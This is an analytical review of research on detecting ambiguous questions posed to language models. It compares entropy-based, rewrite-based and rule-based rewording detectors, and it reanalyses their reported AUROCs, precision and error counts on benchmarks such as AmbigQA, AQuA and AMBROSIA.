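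Most of the errors were false alarms. For the entropy threshold, Shi and colleagues report 32.1 percent false alarms and 7.0 percent misses. These appear to be shares of all questions, because they add up to roughly the error rate. Since only about 42 percent of the questions were clear, the threshold flagged about three-quarters of the clear ones as ambiguous. The random forest, with 25.4 percent false alarms, flagged about 60 percent of them. If each method is treated as a yes-or-no detector, the AUROC calculated from the same figures is about 0.56 for the threshold and 0.61 for the forest.

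The passages also reveal part of the answer. A passage about Dami Im next to one about Simon & Garfunkel shows that there are two candidates, and a real system wouldn't know in advance which passages to supply. When Shi and colleagues instead used the top three passages from a search system, the forest's accuracy fell to 58.6 percent, about the same as flagging every question. Its recall rose to 95 percent as it moved toward flagging everything. F1 hardly changes with that kind of shift, and it fell by less than two points, which is why they describe the decline as slight.

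The method did better on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, where the forest reached 70.8 percent. Entropy over answers may therefore be more useful when the model answers from a single text and the ambiguity lies within that text.

### Questions made ambiguous on purpose

When a detector disagrees with one of AmbigQA's disputed labels, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem in *Why Don't You Know?* by writing 539 questions in three versions each. The clear version has one right answer. The open version has one meaning but several right answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The ambiguous version is the clear one with a necessary detail removed. In an example from their instructions, a question about the first club to win three named football cups is changed to refer to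 "all three of those tournaments" without naming them.

GPT-5 drafted the questions, and graduate students checked them. GPT-5 was poor at writing the ambiguous versions. Of 592 drafts, the students accepted 348, edited 218 and rejected 26.

Goloburda and colleagues then tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. They discarded each model's most uncertain answers first and checked how much the accuracy of the rest improved. A score of 1 means the measure ranked the answers perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than discarding at random. An answer to an ambiguous question counted as wrong unless the model asked for clarification.

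Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on clear questions alone, 0.444 on clear and ambiguous questions together, and 0.429 on the open questions. Adding ambiguous questions to the clear ones lowered the scores of all 16 measures by between 0.11 and 0.22.

The two declines have opposite causes. Open questions produce varied answers even when the model knows the subject well, so a detector based on disagreement would raise false alarms. On ambiguous questions, the models tended to answer the same reading each time, which leads to misses. Goloburda and colleagues' distributions for Gemma-3-12B show lower uncertainty on ambiguous questions than on clear questions that the model got wrong.

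Ambiguous questions made up most of the "wrong" answers in the mixed set, so a score of 0.444 suggests that they still had higher entropy than clear questions the models answered correctly. Goloburda and colleagues don't report how well entropy separates ambiguous questions from clear ones, which would be the closest equivalent to Cole and colleagues' test.

The models asked for clarification in at most 3.5 percent of cases, and GPT-4.1 never did. But the prompt included an instruction to answer in one short sentence and provide only the answer, which discourages clarifying questions, so the low rate is better evidence of how models behave under that instruction than of whether they can notice a missing detail.

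### What three years of changes achieved

Grouping answers by meaning, rather than by exact match as Cole and colleagues did, has made little difference. Shi and colleagues tried a model that judges whether answers imply each other, but it didn't work for them. Semantic entropy, which groups answers this way, scored only 0.54 in Staliūnaitė and colleagues' test.

The larger gains came from adding information that the sampled answers don't contain. Shi and colleagues' forest beat the base rate only when given passages already known to contain the answers, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues' hidden-state classifiers needed human labels for training. Without such information, answer disagreement predicts AmbigQA's labels about as poorly with newer models as it did with PaLM.

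## Disagreement among sampled readings tested on three benchmarks

A model's answers to a question may vary because the question has several readings or because the model is guessing, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two causes. One model rewrites the question in several ways, and the same model or another answers each version several times. If the answers change from one version to another, the question is probably ambiguous, but if they vary just as much within a single version, the model probably doesn't know the answer.

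### Splitting the spread of answers

For a question q with rewrites C and answers A, the method splits the entropy of the answers into two parts:

H(A | q) = MI(A; C | q) + Σ P(c | q) H(A | c)

H(A | q) is the entropy of all the answers pooled. The sum is the average entropy of the answers to a single rewrite, which Hou and colleagues mostly attribute to missing knowledge. The remainder, MI(A; C | q), is the mutual information between answers and rewrites. It measures how much the answer depends on which rewrite the model receives, and Hou and colleagues use it as the ambiguity score.

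The examples below are invented. Each has two equally likely rewrites, and all the figures are in bits.

| Question and model | All answers pooled | Average within a rewrite | Ambiguity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake question, model knows both films | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Snake question, model knows the 1967 cast but wavers between two actors for 2016 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Question about the 1967 film only, model wavers between two actors | 1 | 1 | 0 |

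Answer disagreement is 1 bit for the model that has information about both films and also for the model that is guessing about one film, but the ambiguity score differs between the two models.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the rewrites. The method reached an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for a direct verdict. With only 200 questions, the margin of error is roughly 0.07 either way, much smaller than the gap. When a small Llama 3 model wrote the rewrites instead, AUROC was 0.671.

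Both rewriting models had examples of what AmbigQA's annotators count as ambiguous. GPT-4's prompt contained the 16 most similar questions as worked examples, and Hou and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on AmbigQA's training set. Part of the improvement over semantic entropy may therefore come from learning how these annotators judge ambiguity.

With the annotators' own rewrites, AUROC rose to 0.898. This is not a fair score for a detector, because AmbigQA has human rewrites only for questions labeled ambiguous, so using them reveals much of the label. It does suggest that GPT-3.5 usually gives different answers to the right rewrites, and that writing them is the harder step. With machine-written rewrites, AUROC reached 0.813 on instructions that Hou and colleagues made ambiguous in obvious ways.

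### Dropping the answers

Nahum and colleagues also use rewrites but don't answer them. They prompt a model twice for rewrites, delete exact duplicates, group the rest by reading, and use the entropy over these readings as their score.

Optionally weighting the readings by the model's own likelihood estimates can change the score considerably. "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could refer to American, Canadian or Australian money. If the rewrites divide equally among the three countries, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If the model assigns a 90 percent likelihood to the American reading and 6 and 4 percent to the other two, the entropy falls to 0.57 bits.

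Nahum and colleagues defend leaving out the answers with three propositions. Calculated over readings D instead of rewrites, Hou and colleagues' ambiguity score is

MI(A; D | q) = H(A | q) − Σ P(d | q) H(A | d)

Answers are redundant if each reading has exactly one answer and no two readings share an answer. In that case H(A | d) is 0 for every reading, and each answer is just another name for its reading, so

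MI(A; D | q) = H(D | q)

The snake question fits this description for a model that knows both films. Asking the model for the two actors gives the same 1 bit as counting the two films.

The score hides ambiguity if all the readings lead to the same answers. If P(a | d) is identical for every reading, then

MI(A; D | q) = 0, even when H(D | q) > 0

For an AmbigQA question about whether the bomber *Memphis Belle* was the first to complete 25 missions, the model wrote nine rewrites that covered six readings, including the first B-17 to do so and the first whose crew returned home. It answered "No" to each all ten times, so the answer-based score is 0, although the readings have an entropy of 2.42 bits. Annotators had labeled the question ambiguous, and Nahum and colleagues treat the identical answers as a failure of the model's knowledge.

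The score can also find ambiguity in a clear question, because a model may respond differently to two rewrites with the same meaning. If there is only one reading but P(a | c) differs between two rewrites c, then

MI(A; C | q) > 0, even though H(D | q) = 0

Suppose two rewordings of a question about the 1967 film mean the same thing. A model answers "Sterling Holloway" 80 percent of the time to one and 40 percent of the time to the other, and names the same other actor the rest of the time. The pooled answers split 60 to 40, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. The average entropy within a rewording is 0.85 bits, so the ambiguity score is 0.12 bits when it should be 0. The proof relies on the fact that mixing two different distributions always gives more entropy than the average of their entropies.

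This last proposition supports grouping rewrites as much as it supports dropping answers. If a program grouped the rewrites perfectly and calculated the score over readings, the false 0.12 bits would disappear. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that real grouping is imperfect. Their comparison doesn't include a detector that groups the rewrites and then answers one from each group.

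Detecting the hidden ambiguity described in the proposition can count as an error on AmbigQA, because annotators marked a question as ambiguous only if they found several answers. A question about the rights to Popeye produced eight rewrites with four readings, covering the comic strips, the trademark, film and television, and merchandise. The answer to all four was King Features Syndicate, and AmbigQA labels the question clear. The answer-based score of 0 matches this label, while the entropy over readings is 2 bits, a false alarm. Nahum and colleagues reasonably argue that the difference between the readings could still matter later in a conversation, but AmbigQA's labels don't take this into account.

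### Results on text, images and databases

Nahum and colleagues compared the methods on three benchmarks. From AmbigQA they took 830 ambiguous and 830 clear questions, excluding questions whose accepted annotations conflicted, which probably makes the labels easier to match. Ambiguous VQA consists of questions about photographs. Its original questions are all ambiguous, so they used human rewrites with a single answer as the clear ones, giving 115 ambiguous and 95 clear questions. The rewrites may be recognizable by their more specific wording alone.

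AMBROSIA contains requests that a system must turn into database queries. The test used 225 ambiguous and 225 clear requests. Some of the ambiguity comes from grammar, as in "Show the teachers and students from Paris", where "from Paris" may apply to both groups or only to the students.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B. GPT-OSS cannot process images, so it was not tested on Ambiguous VQA. All the methods that use rewrites started from the same set of rewrites, so differences between them come from the later steps. One of these methods, spectral uncertainty, comes from *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025). It also splits the spread of answers into two parts, but uses a kind of entropy that accounts for how similar the answers are in meaning.

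The table shows AUROC averaged over the models.

| Method | AmbigQA | Ambiguous VQA | AMBROSIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.629 | 0.530 | 0.588 | 0.582 |
| Number of rewrites | 0.620 | 0.543 | 0.515 | 0.559 |
| Hou and colleagues' score | 0.667 | 0.584 | 0.574 | 0.609 |
| Spectral uncertainty | 0.640 | 0.610 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
| Entropy over readings | 0.651 | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.634 |
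| Entropy over readings, weighted by likelihood | 0.670 | 0.605 | 0.625 | 0.633 |

Nahum and colleagues mainly compare likelihood-weighted entropy, which averaged 63.34 on a scale of 0 to 100, with Hou and colleagues' score, which averaged 60.85. Almost all of this lead comes from AMBROSIA and Ambiguous VQA, and the two are practically tied on AmbigQA. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Hou and colleagues' score reached 0.720, slightly higher than the 0.715 for unweighted entropy over readings but well within the latter's 95 percent confidence interval of 0.689 to 0.738.

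The pattern fits the propositions. AmbigQA's answers are mostly names, dates and numbers, so each reading tends to have its own short answer, and answering adds little variation. In AMBROSIA, one reading can correspond to many differently written database queries. For example, a clear request about the tools in an editing suite produced only two readings but much more varied queries. Entropy over readings still gives a false alarm here, because the six rewrites were split evenly between the two readings, which gives 1 bit for a request labeled clear.

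Weighting readings by likelihood helped on AmbigQA, made little difference on AMBROSIA and hurt on Ambiguous VQA, so the average didn't change. The weighting also did badly in the test with a simulated user, where the system asked for clarification in only 1.1 percent of cases with it and 13.3 percent without it. On AmbigQA, it improved the overall ranking of questions but put too many clear questions near the top.

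The clearest advantage of dropping the answers is that the models generate less text. For each AmbigQA question, they wrote an average of 157 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) with likelihood-weighted entropy and 645 with Hou and colleagues' method. For AMBROSIA, the averages were 196 and 5,073.

### How much depends on the rewrites

Nahum and colleagues also tested whether answer-based scores depend on what the answering model knows. They kept Claude Sonnet 4.5's rewrites and changed only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, larger models scored 1.4 to 4.2 points higher than smaller ones from the same family on the 0-to-100 scale. This difference must come from the answers, which supports the claim that missing knowledge affects the ambiguity score. The evidence from AMBROSIA is mixed, because the smaller Claude model scored higher.

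Comparing the same experiment with the main results, in which each model wrote its own rewrites, shows a larger effect. The figures below are AUROCs for Hou and colleagues' score on AmbigQA.

| Model that answers | Its own rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.5's rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.640 | 0.727 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.641 | 0.703 |

Better rewrites raised the score by 6 to 9 points. Llama 3.2 11B scored 0.688 when it answered Claude's rewrites, higher than the 90-billion-parameter version scored with its own. The choice of model for grouping rewrites mattered less. With Claude's rewrites, entropy over readings scored 0.715 when Claude grouped them, 0.705 with GPT-OSS and 0.698 with Llama.

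So keeping or dropping the answers affects results on AmbigQA less than the choice of model that rewrites the questions. The rewriting prompt also follows AmbigQA closely. It lists unclear references, properties, times, places and answer types as sources of ambiguity, much like the categories in the AmbigQA paper, and includes similar questions from the training set as examples. A model that rewrites questions well with this prompt may be good at imitating AmbigQA's annotators, but not necessarily at recognizing ambiguity in general.

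The grouping method matters more than the choice of grouping model. Grouping Claude's rewrites by the similarity of their numerical representations gave 0.660, which is worse than counting the rewrites (0.687). Rewrites of the same question share most of their words, and two readings can differ only in a small detail, such as the year.

### What the scores mean for individual questions

An AUROC of 0.715 still leaves many errors. Nahum and colleagues report how many rewrites and readings Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced for the 1,660 AmbigQA questions, which is enough to calculate the results of some simple flagging rules.

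| Flag the question if Claude gives | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rewrite | 89% | 59% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Any reading after grouping | 83% | 50% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Four or more readings | 27% | 10% | 0.73 | 0.17 |

Claude rewrote most of the clear questions. Grouping removed some of these false alarms because many of the rewrites were paraphrases of one another. On average, it reduced 2.99 rewrites to 1.41 readings for clear questions, and 5.37 to 2.75 for ambiguous ones. A strict rule avoids most false alarms but misses nearly three-quarters of the ambiguous questions.

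Grouping can also remove real differences. For one question labeled ambiguous, about a basketball record, the program merged rewrites about the record figure with rewrites about who held it. It kept only the distinction between the regular season and the playoffs.

### CLARA

CLARA, a method by Rosseeuw, Bahaj and Ghogho (2025), also scores rewrites without answering them. It samples several batches of rewrites and uses a model that compares pairs of questions to measure how different they are. Nahum and colleagues ran it on AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got AUROCs from 0.688 to 0.730, depending on the settings.

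The top of that range is slightly higher than the 0.720 for Hou and colleagues' score and the 0.715 for entropy over readings. But CLARA generated its own batches instead of using the shared rewrites, so the comparison doesn't show that its way of measuring differences is better. The top of its range is also the best of several settings, which favors it. Still, three quite different ways of scoring Claude's rewrites reach almost the same agreement with AmbigQA's labels.

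### Simulating the user's reply

INTENT-SIM, from *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025), samples readings by simulating a conversation. A model writes one clarifying question and then samples ten replies that a user might give. A second model groups replies that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy across the groups.

One of their examples is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model asks whether the user means awards won or nominations. The simulated user means awards won in four of five replies and nominations in the other, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. Because all the replies answer the same clarifying question, the score can miss readings it doesn't mention.

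Lee and colleagues also apply their objection about answer disagreement to simulated replies. Simulated users could differ on whether "Where is the Colosseum?" asks for the city or the country, but the answer "Rome, Italy" satisfies both readings.

Zhang and Choi tested how well INTENT-SIM picks out questions that a model gets wrong but would answer correctly after clarification, rather than scoring it against human ambiguity labels. This target excludes ambiguous questions that the model already answers as intended and those it would still get wrong after clarification.

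On AmbigQA questions, INTENT-SIM did about as well as answer disagreement, in tests with models that are now several generations old. With GPT-3, the AUROC was 0.628 for INTENT-SIM and 0.625 for answer disagreement, and clarifying the top-ranked 30 percent of questions with either method gave 49 percent of the improvement available from clarifying all of them. INTENT-SIM had a higher AUROC than answer disagreement with one Llama 2 model (0.570 to 0.552) and a lower one with a smaller Llama 2 model (0.501 to 0.532).

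In the preprint, Zhang and Choi (2023) attribute the low AUROCs partly to sampling only ten replies. Ten replies can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, and many questions share the same few combinations. Questions with the same combination get identical scores, so the method can't rank them against each other.

Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. Most existing detectors were close to chance in Tang and colleagues' model-specific test, which used models up to GPT-5.5. Those detectors were INTENT-SIM, CLARA, Hou and colleagues' score and a modified version of APA, which measures how much a model's uncertainty falls after it rewrites the question. But the test's labels did not record whether people considered the question ambiguous.

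### What people usually mean

Zhang and Choi's data also contain evidence about which reading people intend. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but hardly anyone means that. Zhang and Choi argue that a yes-or-no label leaves out this information, and that a system may do better to answer without asking for clarification when one reading is much more common than the others.

To estimate what people mean, they used the original answers in Natural Questions, which annotators had written before AmbigQA listed the alternatives. They treated each answer as a sample of what an asker might have intended and matched it to the AmbigQA reading with the same answer. They dropped questions whose answer matched no reading or more than one. This left 652 ambiguous questions with 1,951 readings, about three per question.

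They then tested models in two ways, counting all readings equally or counting only the sampled one. Without clarification, GPT-3 was right 22.7 percent of the time when all readings counted equally and 51.8 percent when only the sampled one did. GPT-3's default reading was therefore often the one that the Natural Questions annotators had chosen.

Part of this gap reflects GPT-3's knowledge rather than its ability to infer intent. Even when a clarification told it which reading applied, it scored 61.8 percent on the sampled readings and 40.8 percent with all readings counted equally, so it knew more about the common readings than the rare ones. Clarification raised its score by 10.0 percentage points on the sampled readings and 18.1 points with all readings counted equally. A test that gives every reading the same weight therefore makes clarification look nearly twice as useful as one that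 gives common readings more weight.

Human annotators can label a question "ambiguous" whether 98 percent of people understand it the same way or people split evenly between two readings. A detector that estimated those shares perfectly would compute entropies of 0.14 bits and 1 bit. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, it would flag only the evenly split question. The other would count as a miss on the benchmark, even though asking for clarification would annoy nearly everyone. A detector that gives equal weight to every conceivable reading can match the labels better but be worse at deciding when to ask.

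The data can't show how many AmbigQA questions are like the Boston example. Each question has only one sampled intent, which isn't enough to distinguish a 60–40 split between readings from a 98–2 split, and that intent comes from an annotator instead of the person who typed the query. Measuring the split would require asking many people what they would mean by the same words. Zhang and Choi consider the true distribution impractical to collect because it changes with time, place and individual preference.

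## Small wording changes tested on text and image questions

Many detectors have a language model paraphrase a question several times and answer each paraphrase, then treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of ambiguity. Chen and colleagues argue that paraphrasing can remove the ambiguity before the detector measures it. Paraphrasing a question requires interpreting it, which for an ambiguous question usually means choosing one reading. For example, a model might paraphrase the snake question as "Which actor was Kaa in the 1967 *Jungle Book* film?", which has only one right answer.

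The argument also holds only if the model's paraphrases all use the same reading. If half concern the 1967 film and half the 2016 film, the answers will still differ. Hou and colleagues rely on such differences, and they prompt the model for rewrites that state different readings. With an ordinary request for a paraphrase, the rewrites are more likely to all use the same reading.

Chen and colleagues therefore reword questions without letting any model interpret them. Each edit has to be small, has to leave ambiguous questions ambiguous and clear ones clear, and has to follow from the surface of the text. They motivate this with the information bottleneck, a principle for deciding what to keep when compressing data:

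minimize I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

Here, X is the original question, T is the reworded question, Y is the ambiguity label, I is the mutual information between two of these variables, and β is a weight. The second term favors rewordings that preserve the ambiguity, while the first favors discarding everything else about the original question. Small edits discard little. Chen and colleagues don't calculate either term, so the formula explains their aim better than it explains why they chose these edits.

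### Rewording by rule

The first of their two detectors needs only the model's answers. It applies eleven fixed rules, each wherever it fits the question.

| Rules | Example |
|---|---|
| Swap a verb, noun, adjective or adverb for a synonym (4 rules) | "What is the largest city?" becomes "What is the biggest city?" |
| Expand or form a contraction (2) | "Who's the author?" becomes "Who is the author?" |
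| Add a prefix in the style of a test, a conversation or an instruction (3) | "Hey so" before the question |
| Expand the question word (1) | "Who won?" becomes "Which person won?" |
| Rephrase the question word (1) | "How did it happen?" becomes "By what means did it happen?" |

The synonyms come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. The program takes a synonym from the word's most frequent sense and adjusts its tense or number.

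The second detector needs access to the model's internal calculations to find the words that most affect the output. The simplest version calculates how sharply the probability of the first piece of the model's most likely answer would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. The detector then replaces each of the three most influential words with up to four WordNet synonyms. Two other ways of ranking the words gave similar results, with AUROCs about 0.02 apart at most.

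An edit can settle how an ambiguous question is read, even though neither detector understands the question. Changing "Who sings 'What a Beautiful Name'?" to "Which person sings" would rule out the group and leave only its lead singer. Taking synonyms only from an ambiguous word's most frequent sense also settles what the word means. Other edits produce odd English, such as "Who prevailed the game?", one of Chen and colleagues' examples.

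To check that the edits preserve meaning, they compared numerical representations of the text before and after editing and found average similarities from 0.88 to 0.999. For text questions, they included the surrounding passage, which the edits hardly change, so the high similarities are weak evidence that the questions themselves kept their meaning. For image questions, they compared only the question, and the averages ranged from 0.88 to 0.92.

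### From pooled answers to a score

The model answers the original question five times and each reworded version once. A second model then estimates how likely each answer is to imply each of the others, and the average over both directions gives every pair an agreement between 0 and 1. The dispersion score is

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

where the λ are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the agreements (the normalized graph Laplacian). In effect, U is a soft count of different answers. For two answers with agreement a, it works out to 2/(1 + a), which is 1 if they agree fully, 1.33 if a is 0.5, and 2 if they don't agree at all.

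When every pair of answers either agrees fully or not at all, U equals the number of distinct answers, regardless of how often each occurs. Suppose 16 answers to the snake question split 8 to 8 between Holloway and Johansson, and 16 answers to another question split 15 to 1. U is 2 for both questions, while entropy would be 1 bit for the first and 0.34 bits for the second. A single mistake can therefore raise U as much as an even split between two readings.

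### Results on four benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on two sets of text questions and two sets of image questions. They drew 500 text questions from AmbigQA, attaching a Wikipedia passage to each, and 200 from Abg-CoQA, half of them ambiguous. The image sets were AQuA and VQ-FA, with 720 questions each. VQ-FA concerns uncertainty about which part of a picture a question refers to.

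The text tests used the open models Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. The image tests used Gemma again, along with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-8B. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the models. "Answer disagreement" covers semantic entropy and two dispersion scores, all computed from ten answers to the original question.

| Method | AmbigQA with passage | Abg-CoQA | AQuA | VQ-FA |
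|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0.501–0.545 | 0.509–0.542 | 0.359–0.719 | 0.477–0.563 |
| Answer disagreement | 0.491–0.558 | 0.493–0.565 | 0.551–0.674 | 0.477–0.587 |
| Rewording by rule | 0.501–0.630 | 0.615–0.650 | 0.748–0.790 | 0.563–0.603 |
| Rewording guided by model internals | 0.530–0.563 | 0.580–0.629 | 0.708–0.714 | 0.594–0.636 |

On AmbigQA, rewording by rule beat the best existing method only with Qwen, scoring 0.630 against 0.525. It scored 0.501 with Llama and 0.516 with Gemma, while answer disagreement scored 0.558 with both. The detector that uses model internals beat that 0.558 by at most 0.005, which is well within the margin of error of about 0.05 either way for 500 questions.

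A single rewording rule produced most of Qwen's gain. The same dispersion score was 0.498 without rewording, 0.587 with one rule, and 0.630 with nine or all eleven. Chen and colleagues suggest that the passages explain the weak results on AmbigQA, since a long passage may lead the model to the same reading however the question is worded. They report no results without the passages, though Su and Cardie compared direct verdicts with and without them.

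The gains on Abg-CoQA are more consistent. Both detectors beat every existing method with all three models, although the margin of error with 200 questions is about 0.08. The comparison isn't quite even, because the new detectors can pool up to 16 or 17 answers per question, while the existing methods used ten.

The direct verdict could also have been a stronger baseline. When the prompt told the Qwen models to decide whether a question was ambiguous before answering or asking for clarification, the verdict's average AUROC across the four sets rose from 0.488 to 0.574. That closes more than half the gap to rewording by rule, which scored 0.641. On AQuA, Gemma's plain direct verdict scored 0.719, slightly above the 0.714 for the detector that uses Gemma's internals. Qwen's scored 0.359, so it usually gave clear questions a higher probability of being ambiguous than ambiguous ones.

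### Does paraphrasing erase ambiguity?

Chen and colleagues tested their main argument on AQuA with Qwen2.5-VL-3B by replacing their own edits with paraphrases from a language model. AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.637, and the average dispersion of answers to ambiguous questions fell below its level with no rewording. They conclude that paraphrasing can remove ambiguity that ordinary sampling would have detected.

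The fall in dispersion fits this conclusion, but the AUROCs support it only weakly. Sampling answers to the original question scored 0.644, which is 0.007 more than paraphrasing, with a margin of error of about 0.04. So paraphrasing didn't improve detection or clearly make it worse. Dispersion may also have fallen because a language model's paraphrases usually read naturally, while a swapped synonym can produce a strange sentence that makes the answers vary whether or not the question is ambiguous.

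In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues separated understanding the question from rewriting it freely. They gave a language model the same eleven rules as instructions, so it had to read the question but could change only what the rule named.

| Benchmark (Qwen models) | Rules run by a program | Rules run by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | 0.615 | 0.598 |
| AmbigQA with passage | 0.630 | 0.617 |
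| AQuA | 0.755 | 0.715 |
| VQ-FA | 0.563 | 0.538 |

The language model did worse on all four, by 0.013 to 0.040. Chen and colleagues take this as further support. But the loss should be much larger if understanding a question were enough to erase its ambiguity. On AQuA, the rules still scored 0.715 when a language model applied them, well above the 0.644 for no rewording and slightly above the 0.708 in the paraphrase test. Most of the damage seems to come from the freedom to rewrite the whole sentence.

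Paraphrases of a question seem to carry some sign of its ambiguity. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 20 reworded or expanded versions of each question and measured how far apart the versions were, without answering them. They represented each version as a vector of length 1 and took the logarithm of a determinant that grows as the vectors spread out. For two vectors with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0 for identical versions and 0.19 when s is 0.9.

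This detector was right on 55.7 percent of 5,000 AmbigQA questions, half of them ambiguous, and on 58.0 percent of CLAMBER's. Its F1 on AmbigQA was 0.676, while flagging every question would score 0.667. Its AmbigQA results are only slightly better than chance, as Chen and colleagues' argument would predict. On a balanced set, a yes-or-no detector's accuracy equals its AUROC, so its accuracy there is also well below the AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.67 that Nahum and colleagues got on AmbigQA by asking models to spell out different readings. Asking for a paraphrase and asking for the possible readings are different tasks, so poor results from the first are only weak evidence against the second.

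The claim that paraphrasing erases ambiguity is based on one small model and one set of image questions. Chen and colleagues report no free-paraphrase test on AmbigQA, where ambiguity more often concerns facts about the world than something visible in a picture.

### How AQuA defines ambiguity

In *AQuA*, Jang and Kim (2026) had GPT-5 write questions at four levels of ambiguity about photographs. They chose the photographs by how many prominent objects each contained, scoring prominence by an object's size and its distance from the center.

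| Level | Photograph | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | What food is on the baking tray? | Answer |
| 1 | One prominent object | How many pillows are on it? | Answer, stating what "it" means |
| 2 | Two or three | What is on this plate? | List the possibilities |
| 3 | Five or more | What color is this skier's jacket? | Ask which one |

Three online workers said how they would respond to each of 200 questions, 50 per level. The majority chose to answer directly for 48 of the 50 Level 1 questions. At both Level 2 and Level 3, the majority chose the intended response for only 32 of the 50 questions, partly because people disagreed about when a list becomes too long.

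So people hardly treat Level 1 questions as ambiguous. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) counts Levels 0 and 1 as clear and Level 2 as ambiguous. Chen and colleagues don't state which levels they counted as ambiguous, but their error counts add up to 540 ambiguous questions and 180 clear ones. With 180 questions per level, that split would result from counting Levels 1 to 3 as ambiguous and only Level 0 as clear.

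If that is how they divided the questions, a keyword search would outscore every detector in the table, because Jang and Kim's prompts banned words such as "this", "that" and "it" from Level 0 questions and required them at the other levels. The new detectors use no labels, so they can't have learned this shortcut. But the photographs also differ, and answers about a crowded scene may vary simply because the model has trouble seeing the details. Scores on VQ-FA, the other image set, were much lower, which suggests that AQuA's design accounts for some of the 0.79.

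Riedler and colleagues got much better results on AQuA with a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states for 900 labeled examples. It correctly classified 93.8 percent of 600 questions, half of which were ambiguous by the researchers' definition. The classifier may have learned to use differences in the number of objects between AQuA's levels, but the result shows that the model's internal states contain far more information about the labels than the variation in its answers does.

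The same researchers also found that questions a language model has rewritten to be ambiguous can still seem clear to a person. Their annotator checked 1,928 questions from ClearVQA, a set of image questions in which a model had removed details from clear questions to try to make them ambiguous. The annotator judged only 52 percent ambiguous, rated 33 percent clear, and discarded the rest as uncertain or poor.

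### Hits and errors on AQuA

Chen and colleagues analyzed the errors of their best result, rewording by rule with Gemma-3-27B, which had an AUROC of 0.790.

| | Labeled ambiguous | Labeled clear |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 376 | 46 |
| Not flagged | 164 | 134 |

The detector's precision is 0.89 (376/422) and its recall is 0.70 (376/540). It agrees with the labels on 510 of the 720 questions, or 0.708, against 0.543 expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.36.

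The detector's precision is high largely because 75 percent of the test questions are labeled ambiguous. Flagging every question would give a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86, higher than the detector's F1 of 0.78. If only half the questions were ambiguous and the detector flagged ambiguous and unambiguous questions at the same rates as it does here, its precision would be 0.73.

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximizes recall minus the share of clear questions flagged (0.70 − 0.26 = 0.44). They chose it on the same 720 questions they used to measure these rates, so the detector would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

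In 154 of the 164 misses, the ambiguity is in what a word such as "this" refers to. That share largely reflects the design of AQuA, where nearly all the ambiguous questions are meant to work this way. In 69 of these cases, the model gave at most two distinct answers across all the rewordings. It apparently took the word to mean the same object in the picture, whichever synonym or prefix was used.

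Whether a steady answer is a mistake depends on the question's level. In a photograph full of skiers, a steady answer to "What color is this skier's jacket?" hides a real ambiguity. But when a bed dominates the photograph, nearly all the workers would have wanted a steady "two" in answer to "How many pillows are on it?" If Level 1 questions are labeled "ambiguous", some of the 164 misses match human judgment better than the labels do. The published counts don't break the misses down by level.

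Of the 46 false alarms, 22 are counting questions, and many others depend on fine visual detail. These questions are clear, but the model's answers vary because it miscounts or reads the image differently each time. Rewording the question doesn't fix this weakness of answer disagreement, which also affects text questions.

### Clear questions with unstable answers

Chen and colleagues' attempt to improve the answers to clear questions gives further evidence that those answers can be unstable. They picked up to three rewordings that increased the dispersion for a question, told the model its most frequent answer to each, and asked the original question again. If no rewording increased the dispersion, they left the prompt unchanged, so any improvement comes from questions whose answers became less stable with rewording.

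The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-4B's answers that exactly matched a reference answer. As a control, Chen and colleagues also collected extra answers by asking the questions again in their original wording.

| Questions | First answer | Re-asked with extra answers | Re-asked with rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | 12.2 | 20.9 | 26.5 |
| AmbigQA, clear | 16.3 | 25.2 | 34.4 |
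| Abg-CoQA, ambiguous | 22.8 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| Abg-CoQA, clear | 17.1 | 20.3 | 25.2 |

On AmbigQA, clear questions gained 18 points and ambiguous ones 14. Chen and colleagues explain that many questions labeled clear still make the model's answers unstable, so the detector responds to something broader than human-labeled ambiguity. Mistaken labels probably account for little of this, since Lee and colleagues found that labelers had missed a reading in only 15 of 1,074 AmbigQA questions labeled clear.

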